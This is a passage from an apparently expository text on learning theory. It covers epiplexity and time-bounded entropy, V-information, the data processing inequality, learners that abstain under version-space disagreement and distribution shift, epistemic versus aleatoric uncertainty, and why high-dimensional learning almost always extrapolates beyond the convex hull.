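where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode X with the program's help. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. The two parts of the minimum are then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of X, which measures the structure a program can capture in the time allowed. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

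For example, let X consist of 500 coin tosses followed by a copy of them. A program that treats all 1,000 bits as random might be 50 bits long and leave 1,000 to encode, for a total of 1,050. A program that treats the first half as random and copies it might be 80 bits long and leave 500 to encode, for a total of 580. If no program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 80 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 500. For 1,000 independent coin tosses, the epiplexity would be the length of the simplest program and the time-bounded entropy would be about 1,000.

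For the output of a pseudorandom generator with a k-bit seed and n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that, under any polynomial time limit,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(s)) ≤ n + c and S(G(s)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a constant and H and S are the time-bounded quantities. If n is a million and no efficient test has an advantage above one in a billion, then nε is 0.001. The time-bounded entropy is at least 999,997 bits, compared with a Shannon entropy of 256, and the epiplexity is essentially constant. To the bounded observer, the string is almost pure noise.

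The proof turns any good model into a test. Suppose a fast program P assigns unusually high probabilities to the generator's outputs. The test flags every string x with P(x) ≥ 2^−(n−t). Since probabilities sum to one, at most 2^(n−t) strings qualify, so the test flags a truly random string with probability at most 2^−t. It flags a generator output with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these bounds for t = 1, 2, …, n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average.

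The theorem concerns a program chosen before the seed, and it needs the average over seeds. If one output were fixed in advance, a short program could contain its seed and print the string.

Time limits also make the order of the data matter. By Shannon's measure, learning X and Y yields the same total information in either order. But someone who reads two large primes can predict their product, while no known method lets someone who reads the product first quickly predict the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy can depend on the order, assuming that some one-way function permutes the strings of each length.

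Proving that anything has high epiplexity is much harder. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that there are random variables on n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log n is about 20. They acknowledge that this is very little structure, and they prove that such variables exist without constructing one. The proof uses pairs (x, F(x)), where F is a function with a secret key, and no efficient program without the key can distinguish F from a random function. A program that contains the key compresses the pairs well. There are too few very short programs to do this for every key, so for some keys the best program must be longer.

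This proof also shows that the definition of epiplexity doesn't fully match its usual description as a measure of what a bounded observer can extract from data. For nearly every key, an efficient learner that sees only the pairs can't find a program that compresses them well, because finding one would distinguish F from a random function. The definition limits how long P* may run but not how long it takes to find P*. High epiplexity therefore means that a fast program capturing the structure exists, but not that a learner can feasibly find it.

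### Measuring text, chess and pictures

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. A network's file size would overstate what it has learned, since a large network stores many numbers even after little training. For their simpler estimate, they measure the network's loss, in bits, on each new example before training on it, then add up how far each loss exceeds the final one. If the losses are 8, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once.

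A more rigorous method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify each example to someone who has the student as trained so far. These bits can be used to rebuild the final student. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, though the two usually rank data sets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues applied the rigorous method to web text, chess games from the website Lichess and greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained networks with up to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters or pixels of each kind, and allowed 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for rebuilding the network and encoding the data. The paper's main text gives the size of each encoded data set as 5 billion, but a caption gives it as 1 billion. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The pictures contained the most information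 in total but had the lowest epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even for web text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

They also extrapolate to larger data sets with published formulas for how loss falls as networks and training sets grow. With unlimited computing, the simpler estimate for a data set of D tokens (pieces of text or of a picture) becomes

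S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens, their constants for text give about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes. Their constants for 32-by-32 pictures give about 0.6 gigabytes.

These figures depend on the type of network and on how the data is presented. For example, replacing raw pixels with codes for larger patches considerably raised the estimated epiplexity of pictures. Finzi and colleagues doubt that imperfections in their method would reverse large differences between data sets. The measurements are better evidence for the ranking of data sets than for the exact number of bits in each.

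### Fixing the models instead of the time

One can also limit the observer to a family of predictive models, V, as Yilun Xu and colleagues did in 2020 when they defined V-information. The V-entropy of Y is the smallest average number of bits that a model in V can use to encode Y. The V-information that X carries about Y is how much this number falls when the models may use X.

Suppose the data are two independent coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and Y is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Let V contain only models that read one position in the data. Neither toss alone helps predict Y, so the V-information is zero, although the Shannon information is one bit. Now suppose a program compares the tosses and appends the result as a third bit. A model in V can predict Y perfectly by reading that bit, so the V-information rises to one bit. The Shannon information stays the same because the third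 bit was computed entirely from the existing data.

This example needs no cryptography, and the line it draws is as definite as the family of models. But the line depends on which family is chosen. A slightly larger family that included models comparing two positions would have extracted the full bit at the start. A time limit depends less on such choices because it admits every program that is fast enough.

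Finzi and colleagues object that V-information ignores the computation needed to find a model. The best member of V might be a network that only unlimited training could produce. Under their own measure, a program must either contain the finished network, which makes it long, or rebuild the network by training, which takes time. Their measure therefore counts work that V-information leaves out, though the secret-key example shows that it also leaves out some of the computation spent searching. They also object that V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable and does not measure structure separately.

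### Whether a learner can gain information by computing

The appended bit bears on a common argument that a learner cannot gain information by computing on what it already has. The argument rests on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let M be an unknown mechanism in the world and D the data it produced, and let Z be anything a learner calculates from D, perhaps with the help of random numbers unrelated to M. Then

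I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; D),

where I(M; D), the mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about M from seeing D.

Suppose M is a fair coin toss that the learner can't see, and an instrument reports the result correctly 90% of the time. One report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. Copying the report a thousand times, or training a network on the copies, leaves the learner with at most 0.53 bits. A second, independent report raises the total to 0.74 bits. The inequality thus implies that no computation on existing data can replace a missing measurement. Young's hidden bit is the extreme case. It left no trace in the training data, so neither the data nor anything a learner could compute from them carries any information about it.

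Physicists face the same limit when they decide what to record. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and automatic systems have microseconds to select which to keep. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe data collection as largely irreversible, since later analysis cannot recover what it missed. Zhao argues more generally that no amount of computing can distinguish between hypotheses when the information that would separate them is missing.

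The inequality does not determine how much of I(M; D) a learner can use. Decrypting the description in the shelter's file would add no Shannon information about the animal, but it would let the learner read the answer.

AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games, shows how much this can matter. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training method fits in a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure there was nothing to discover, because the rules determine the best move in every position. With enough computing, a short program could find that move by examining every possible continuation, but the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero's network lets a bounded player use consequences of the rules that it could not otherwise work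 out in time. AlphaZero could not have learned from self-play which opening a particular human opponent prefers, because the rules do not determine that.

Finzi and colleagues go further and argue that computation can create information for bounded observers. Their theorem covers only random content. It shows that a pseudorandom generator turns a seed with a time-bounded entropy of about k bits into an output with nearly n bits. This adds no knowledge, and anyone who holds the seed can still predict the whole output. Their evidence that computation creates structure comes from experiments with cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each holding a zero or a one, and a cell's next value depended on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Neural networks had to predict the row 48 steps ahead. They quickly learned to do this perfectly under rule 15 but made no progress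 under rule 30. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and steadily, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, and an observer with enough time could simply run them. Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no general bound ties the epiplexity of an output to the length of the program that produced it.

The dispute over systems that train on their own output is therefore about where improvement comes from. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept that limited computing leaves room to make existing information accessible, but deny that a model improves merely by training a successor to reproduce its output. The successor either matches the model exactly or drifts from it, and nothing makes the drift an improvement. Improvement requires a criterion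 other than agreement with the current model, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a program that either runs or fails. AlphaZero has such a criterion because the rules of chess determine who won each game.

The outside correction can shrink over time. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues discuss, each generation mixes a share α of outside data with its predecessor's output, which multiplies the remaining discrepancy by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original discrepancy remains after 99 generations, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of it remains forever. The data processing inequality limits what a closed system can learn about the outside world, but it leaves open how much the system can work out from the rules and data it already has, so it does not rule out self-improvement.

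### A line that moves with computing time

Once T, the universal machine and the source are fixed, P* gives a definite division between structure and noise. Their total is fairly robust, because switching to another universal machine with comparable running times changes it by at most a constant. The division can shift much more. Suppose one program has 100 bits and leaves 900 to encode, while another has 500 and leaves 501. The first has the smaller total by one bit, so the epiplexity is 100. On a machine where the second program is two bits shorter, the smallest total falls by one bit, but the epiplexity rises to 498.

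The line is more stable for a pseudorandom string. Every efficient learner without the seed fails to predict the string, whatever its architecture, training method or prior, so within a given time limit the line does not depend on the choice of learner.

The line moves with the time limit. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells while hiding up to five of the starting cells. The computation needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, much as if the networks were trying every combination of their values. Five hidden cells have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but 256 hidden cells would be as hopeless as guessing the seed.

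More computing can also reduce the amount of structure. In another experiment, networks predicted rule 54 over 64 steps. With little computing, the best networks predicted the final row directly, probably by learning a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing, networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

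The line also depends on prior knowledge. Someone who has the seed can predict all million bits on a computer that cannot predict them without it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, Taşkesen (2026) calls a related effect the "relativity of randomness". In this model, a lesson is noise to a learner who lacks the prerequisites, as when a teacher explains multiplication as repeated addition to a child who can't add. More time with the same explanation would not help the child, but a lesson in addition would.

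The bounded observer cannot recognise which side of the line it is on. If it could reliably tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, it would be a test that the definition of a generator rules out. Its loss is the same in both cases, as it was for Laplace's rule on 0101… and on coin tosses. Anyone who happens to find the seed can run G and show that the string was not random, but even unlimited time doesn't help much in proving that a string is random. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a constant L such that the system can't prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, though nearly all long strings are far more complex than that.

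Some of these results depend on the existence of one-way functions, which is unproven. If P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then one-way functions do not exist, because a guessed seed is quick to check. The theorem about pseudorandom strings would then apply to nothing, and the proofs about high epiplexity and the order of data would lose their premise. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but proving it would also prove that P and NP differ, which no one has done. Rule 30 is also only conjectured to be hard to reverse. The data processing inequality, Chaitin's theorem and the V-information example do not depend on any of these assumptions.

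Learners with too little memory also face a proven limit. Suppose each example is a string of n random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. A learner that can store slightly more than n examples, or about n² bits, can find the positions by solving a system of linear equations. Ran Raz proved in a 2018 paper that a learner with substantially less memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, even with unlimited computation between examples.

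## What the data leave undetermined, and learners that may answer "I don't know"

If a learner is trained only on bright dogs and dark cats, its data fit two rules that give different answers for a black dog, and no amount of computing can determine which answer is right. But a learner that keeps track of every rule that fits its data can notice the disagreement and abstain, or answer "I don't know".

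### The region of disagreement

Given training data S, the version space is

V = {h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in S}.

An input is settled if every hypothesis in V gives it the same label. All other inputs form the region of disagreement. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, put an input in this region if one hypothesis in V labels it positive and another labels it negative.

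Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the learner has seen 0.2 with a negative label and 0.7 with a positive one. If H contains only threshold rules, "positive from t upwards", then t must be above 0.2 and at most 0.7. All the rules that fit the data agree on numbers up to 0.2 and from 0.7 on, so only the labels between 0.2 and 0.7 are undetermined.

Now suppose the positive region can be any interval. Numbers below 0.2 are still settled, because an interval containing both one of them and 0.7 would also contain 0.2. But the interval can end anywhere from 0.7 upwards, so everything above 0.7 is open too. If the positive region can be any set of numbers, every number except 0.2 and 0.7 is open. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the open share is 50% with thresholds, 80% with intervals and 100% with arbitrary sets.

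The line is exact and depends only on the hypothesis class H and the data. Two learners with the same H and the same data must therefore draw it in the same place, however they search and whichever hypotheses they prefer, but it moves when H changes. For the same reason, a learner can work out where the line falls, though it can't work out its own true error. If the truth is in H, it is also in V, so every settled label is correct.

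Working it out can take a lot of memory. A learner with threshold rules needs to remember only the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, but storing each hypothesis in a version space separately can require an exponential amount of memory, as Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*.

### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turns this idea into a standard for learners called KWIK. In each round, the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or abstains. If it abstains, it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the number of abstentions must stay below a bound B(ε, δ). The true rule must be in H, but an adversary may choose the inputs and their order.

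The standard came out of work on agents that learn by exploring. In one example, an agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network of roads. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the agent knows that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An ordinary learner might fit the weights 1, 1 and 1, which match both facts. It then estimates that the route it took costs 13 and an untried route costs 14, so it never tries the second route, which actually costs 12. A KWIK learner can subtract to find that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, and it can also tell that its data don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1). It tries such a road once and can then calculate the cost of every other road. With three features, it never abstains more than three times.

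For a finite class H without noise, the learner can keep the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the labels seen so far. It predicts when they all agree and abstains when they don't. Each abstention reveals a label that rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times, whereas memorising the outcome for every group could take 1,024 abstentions.

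A learner that always answers can need far fewer corrections. If it predicts what most hypotheses in the version space predict, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a class of 1,024 hypotheses, that is at most ten mistakes, compared with up to 1,023 abstentions for a learner that is not allowed to be wrong.

A KWIK learner may have to abstain far more often than another learner would make mistakes. Suppose exactly one string of n bits is positive and H contains a hypothesis for each string. The KWIK learner must abstain on every new string until it sees the positive one, because any new string could be positive. If the positive string comes last, the learner abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a billion for n = 30. A learner that answers "negative" until it is wrong makes only one mistake.

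Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out what a small allowance of mistakes buys when the learner sees the correct label after every round. To use a single mistake well, the learner follows the majority when the minority contains fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention then eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of them before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and the cautious method finishes the job with at most that many more abstentions. With k mistakes, the total is at most

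(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)).

With a million hypotheses, a learner allowed no mistakes may need up to 999,999 abstentions. Allowing one mistake lowers the bound to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300. Bounds of this kind apply to any finite class, though particular classes can be easier. Zhang and Chaudhuri define a quantity that gives the exact worst-case number of abstentions for each class, including infinite ones, when the best deterministic learner is allowed a given number of mistakes.

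### Abstaining when the inputs change

KWIK learners pay heavily because they must be ready for any input. A learner that can look at the new inputs before it answers has an easier task, even without their labels. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a form of selective prediction for this case, called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a hypothesis h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to use h. For any P and Q and any true rule f in the class, it must ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that

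P(x outside S) + Q(h(x) ≠ f(x) and x in S) ≤ ε.

The learner seldom abstains on inputs from the training distribution P and seldom answers wrongly on inputs from the new distribution Q. It may have to abstain on every input from Q if all of them are unfamiliar. Its abstention rate under Q exceeds its rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region of inputs.

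Abstaining on the whole region of disagreement is safe but sometimes useless. Suppose the positive region may be any interval and all the training labels are negative. A small positive interval could lie between any two neighbouring training numbers, so the label of every unseen number is undetermined. If more than k test inputs fall in a gap without training numbers, the PQ learner abstains on that gap. Elsewhere it answers "negative". The true interval must lie within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the test inputs. It can still answer on most inputs from P, because they seldom fall in a gap that contains many test inputs but no training ones.

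Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this into an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains h in the ordinary way, then searches for another hypothesis in the class that agrees with h on nearly all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search. In the example of the bright dogs and dark cats, the colour and shape rules agree on the training data but disagree on a test set full of black dogs. Rejectron would abstain on the black dogs without determining which rule is right.

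A simple variant of the method was trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where abstaining more often for some groups than others would itself do harm, as with a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people.

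Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of a PQ learner falls like √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n the number of examples, whereas it could fall like d/n if the source of the examples didn't change. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many examples instead of ten times as many, and a matching lower bound shows that no learner can avoid this in general. Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting hypothesis in the class. This problem is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, so nobody expects a fast method for them.

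Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods by letting the learner abstain only on the test source as a whole. In this model, TDS learning for short, the learner either rejects the source or accepts it and returns a hypothesis. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its hypothesis has error at most ε on the test source.
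- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The region of disagreement gives one way to meet both conditions. If the training data place the threshold between 0.498 and 0.502, the learner can count the test inputs in that interval. It accepts if 1% of the test source falls there, because its error then can't exceed 1%, and rejects if 30% does. For more complicated classes, the learner can compare the averages of the training and test inputs, of their pairwise products and so on, and accept if these match.

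Completeness requires very little, so a TDS learner may reject the cattery's photographs because none show dogs, even though its classifier would label every one correctly. The learner's speed depends on assumptions about the training inputs. If these follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, TDS learning of linear separators, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, takes time d^O(log 1/ε). For some other classes, checking the new source takes longer than learning. One example is monotone functions of d bits, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. For a fixed accuracy, ordinary learners need roughly 2^√d time, while every TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

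*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when nothing is known about the training distribution, an efficient method for rejecting whole sources yields an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs, and vice versa. This is surprising because rejecting whole sources looks much cruder. When a TDS learner rejects, it has distinguished the training source from the test source, if only slightly. The construction uses these slight differences to keep dividing the inputs into regions until each region either passes the TDS learner's test or comes almost entirely from one source. The resulting PQ learner uses the accepted hypothesis in regions that passed and abstains where test inputs dominate. Where training inputs dominate, it can answer anything, because few test inputs fall there.

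PQ learning of linear separators is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Because of the equivalence, so is TDS learning of them, unless one assumes something about the training inputs. The difficulty disappears if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses before seeing the test data.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead assumed well-behaved training inputs. They studied rules that join s conditions with "or", where each condition is a list of requirements joined with "and". When the training inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, they cut the time for PQ learning from roughly d to the power √s to roughly d to the power (log s)². Their method repeatedly finds a region that holds a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, and abstains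 there.

A learner can also abstain in the middle of a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert, such as a car that has learned to drive on dry roads and then meets a blizzard. The learner has records of the expert's actions in the old conditions, but in the new ones it has records only of the situations the expert encountered. It follows one policy from its version space and stops as soon as any of a few others, called validators, would act differently. If the expert's policy and K validators came from the same distribution, the expert's would differ from the learner's before any validator did with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators, because each is equally likely to be first. A theorem about two-player games extends the argument to an expert whose policy could be any in the version space.

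### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

Abstaining because the hypotheses disagree is different from being unable to predict a coin toss. A KWIK learner that has to estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, can abstain for 738 tosses while it observes the results, and answer, for example, "60%" from then on. It no longer needs to say "I don't know", even though it still can't predict the next toss.

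A learner that gives probabilities to hypotheses can separate the two in numbers. Let Y be the label of an input x, and let h vary according to the learner's current probabilities. Then

H(Y) = E[H(Y | h)] + I(h; Y).

The left side is the entropy of the learner's overall prediction. The first term on the right, usually called aleatoric uncertainty, is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. The second term, epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between hypothesis and label.

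| Probability of "cat" under each hypothesis | Overall prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The overall prediction is the same in every row, so a classifier's output of "50% cat" alone doesn't show whether finding the right hypothesis would help.

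If every hypothesis assigns definite labels, the epistemic term is above zero exactly where hypotheses with positive probability disagree. Its size depends on how probable the disagreeing hypotheses are. When hypotheses with a combined probability of 1% give a different label from the rest, the input is still open, but the epistemic uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. The epistemic term is therefore a more practical guide than unanimity, although it depends on the prior.

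Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that additional information could in principle reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part it could not. Both descriptions are disputed. Uncertainty about Young's hidden bit counts as epistemic, but more data from the same source would not reduce it. A learner that collects more data whenever epistemic uncertainty is large may therefore collect data that does not help.

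The amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out. Laplace's rule in effect considers only coins of different bias, so it eventually assigns the sequence 0101… one bit of aleatoric uncertainty per step and almost no epistemic uncertainty. For a learner whose hypotheses include alternation, both terms go to zero. The equation holds for both learners, but how it splits the uncertainty depends on each learner's hypotheses. Calling uncertainty "irreducible" can therefore mean only that no hypothesis in the learner's class predicts better.

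Nobody knows the true probabilities in ordinary text, which makes the split hard to test. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger language model as a stand-in for them. If a small model was uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the large one was confident, the study treated the small model's uncertainty as mainly epistemic. Linear classifiers that read the small model's internal activations could predict where the large model would be more confident, and classifiers trained on one kind of text also worked on others. So a learner's internal state can help show which of its uncertainties a stronger learner would resolve. But "unknowable" here is defined relative to one particular larger model, and the line might shift again with a still larger one.

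### When every hypothesis agrees and is wrong

All of these methods treat agreement among hypotheses as knowledge, but in a misspecified class the hypotheses can agree and be wrong. Suppose the positive region is the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, but the learner considers only thresholds. Once it has seen that 0.2 is negative and 0.7 is positive, every remaining threshold labels 0.9 positive, which is false. If the learner saw the true label of 0.9, no threshold would fit and its version space would be empty. But if its training inputs all lie below 0.75, a threshold at 0.6 will always fit them. More data shrink the region of disagreement around 0.6, and a Bayesian learner's epistemic uncertainty about 0.9 falls to zero along with it. The network that has to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog has the same problem.

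An empty version space proves that the truth is outside the class, but in the original KWIK paper, Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to such cases. Detecting misspecification is a separate subject, and a learner that can't detect it has a few other defences.

An obvious remedy is to enlarge the class. Using intervals would have correctly left 0.9 open. But every enlargement leaves more inputs open, and with arbitrary sets the learner cannot determine the label of any input it has not seen. A more modest enlargement has nearly the same effect. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the truth to differ from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. If the learner has seen no exception so far, any unseen input could be one, so even l = 1 leaves every unseen input open. They show that for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often can be forced into at least l mistakes.

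Another reply is to accept some error and bound it. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work extended KWIK to numerical predictions when some hypothesis lies within a known distance Δ of the truth. The learner's answers can then be off by about 2Δ. The guarantee can be weaker for shifted test data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule errs on a share η of both sources, no PQ learner can in general guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is on the order of 10% when η = 1%.

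Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the sharpest bound so far for PQ learning. Take the rule in the class whose combined error on the two sources is smallest, and let λ₁ be its error in training and λ₂ its error on the test source. If e is the lowest training error in the class and r is the permitted rate of abstention in training, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong is at most

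λ₂ + (λ₁ + e)/r + ε.

With λ₁ = e = 0.1%, λ₂ = 0 and r = 5%, this comes to 4% plus ε. Now suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and the test inputs are all above 0.8. The threshold at 0.6 fits the training data perfectly, so e = 0. The rule that labels everything negative has the smallest combined error, since it is right about every test input and wrong about a fifth of the training inputs. The bound is then 0.2/0.05 = 4, or 400%, which gives no guarantee. The learner can't distinguish this case from the favourable one, because λ₁ and λ₂ both depend on test labels that it doesn't have.

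Gangrade and colleagues drop the assumption that abstention is temporary. Their learner chooses among rules that may themselves abstain, and it is compared with the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes. Such a rule always exists because the class includes one that abstains on everything. The rule that always abstains is never wrong, so it never leaves the version space, and the learner can never rely on unanimous agreement among the remaining rules to settle a label.

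Random checking replaces unanimity. When some of the remaining rules predict a label, the learner usually gives one, but with a small probability p it abstains to see the correct answer, then discards every rule that was wrong. At p = 1%, a faulty rule makes about a hundred mistakes on average before a check catches it, and the learner abstains about 10,000 extra times over a million rounds. Over T rounds, the learner can keep its mistakes to about T^μ and its extra abstentions to about T^(1−μ) for any μ between 0 and 1, up to factors that depend on the number of rules. No method has a better trade-off as T grows.

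The checks work only if the learner receives the correct label after abstaining, as when a cheap device passes a hard case to a more accurate system. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting in which the learner receives no label when it abstains. A voice assistant that asks its user to rephrase a question makes the conversation longer and doesn't find out whether its answer would have been right. It gets corrections only by answering, so it has to risk mistakes to discover which of its rules are wrong.

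## Generalising beyond the training data

Most learning systems in use answer every input, even those unlike anything in their training data. A common view of when to trust them divides inputs into two regions. On this view, a system is usually right when it interpolates between known cases, but does little better than guess when it extrapolates beyond the training data. The line between the regions is sharp only if someone can say where the data end.

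### The convex hull

Geometry offers a definite answer. If each input is a list of d numbers, it is a point in d-dimensional space, and the convex hull of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. With one number per input, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. With two, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the usual definition: a learner interpolates on inputs inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates on all others.

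A point can lie outside the hull without looking extreme. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) imagine a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom all the Hispanic patients were aged 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is outside the hull. If one coordinate is 1 for Hispanic patients and 0 for everyone else, an average of training patients has a 1 there only if all of them are Hispanic, and the average age is then between 30 and 40.

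The convex hull of the training data is a definite region, and a learner can check whether an input lies in it by looking for weights that make the input a weighted average of the training examples. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) explains that this is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, although finding all the faces of the hull can be infeasible. But the hull depends on how the inputs are described. Suppose a learner has seen two rectangles, one 1 by 4 and the other 4 by 1. A square of side 2.5 is halfway between them, so it lies in the hull. If the inputs are the logarithms of the sides instead, the halfway point is a square of side 2, and the square of side 2.5 lies outside the hull.

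The hull also becomes nearly useless when inputs have many coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, when d grows,

P(new point in hull) → 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and → 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d.

For d = 100, which is a picture of only 10 by 10 pixels, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10¹³ training points.

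Enclosing a typical new point actually takes far more training points. The theorem, which Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published in 1988, concerns whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others, which happens at a much smaller N. Half of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the surface. A new point in that outer half is inside the hull only if some training point lies at least as far out in the new point's direction, because otherwise every weighted average of the training points falls short of it. Less than 10⁻⁹³ of the ball's volume lies that far out in that direction, so a sample of 10¹³ points would almost never enclose the new point. This correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

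Their experiments, now several years old, found the same thing in real pictures. They took standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs and kept only some of the pixels. As they kept more, the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures fell exponentially, becoming negligible well before they reached full pictures. They then replaced the pixels with 512 internal features of ResNet18, a network trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. With ten of these features, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test pictures lay in the hull. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

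Networks classify many of these test pictures correctly, so by this definition they extrapolate almost all the time and often succeed. Barbiero and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared 109 classification data sets with 2 to 3,758 features and found unexpectedly weak associations between measures of dimension and how well learners generalised, even though the number of features determines how much of the test data the hull can enclose.

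### Distance, density and learned features

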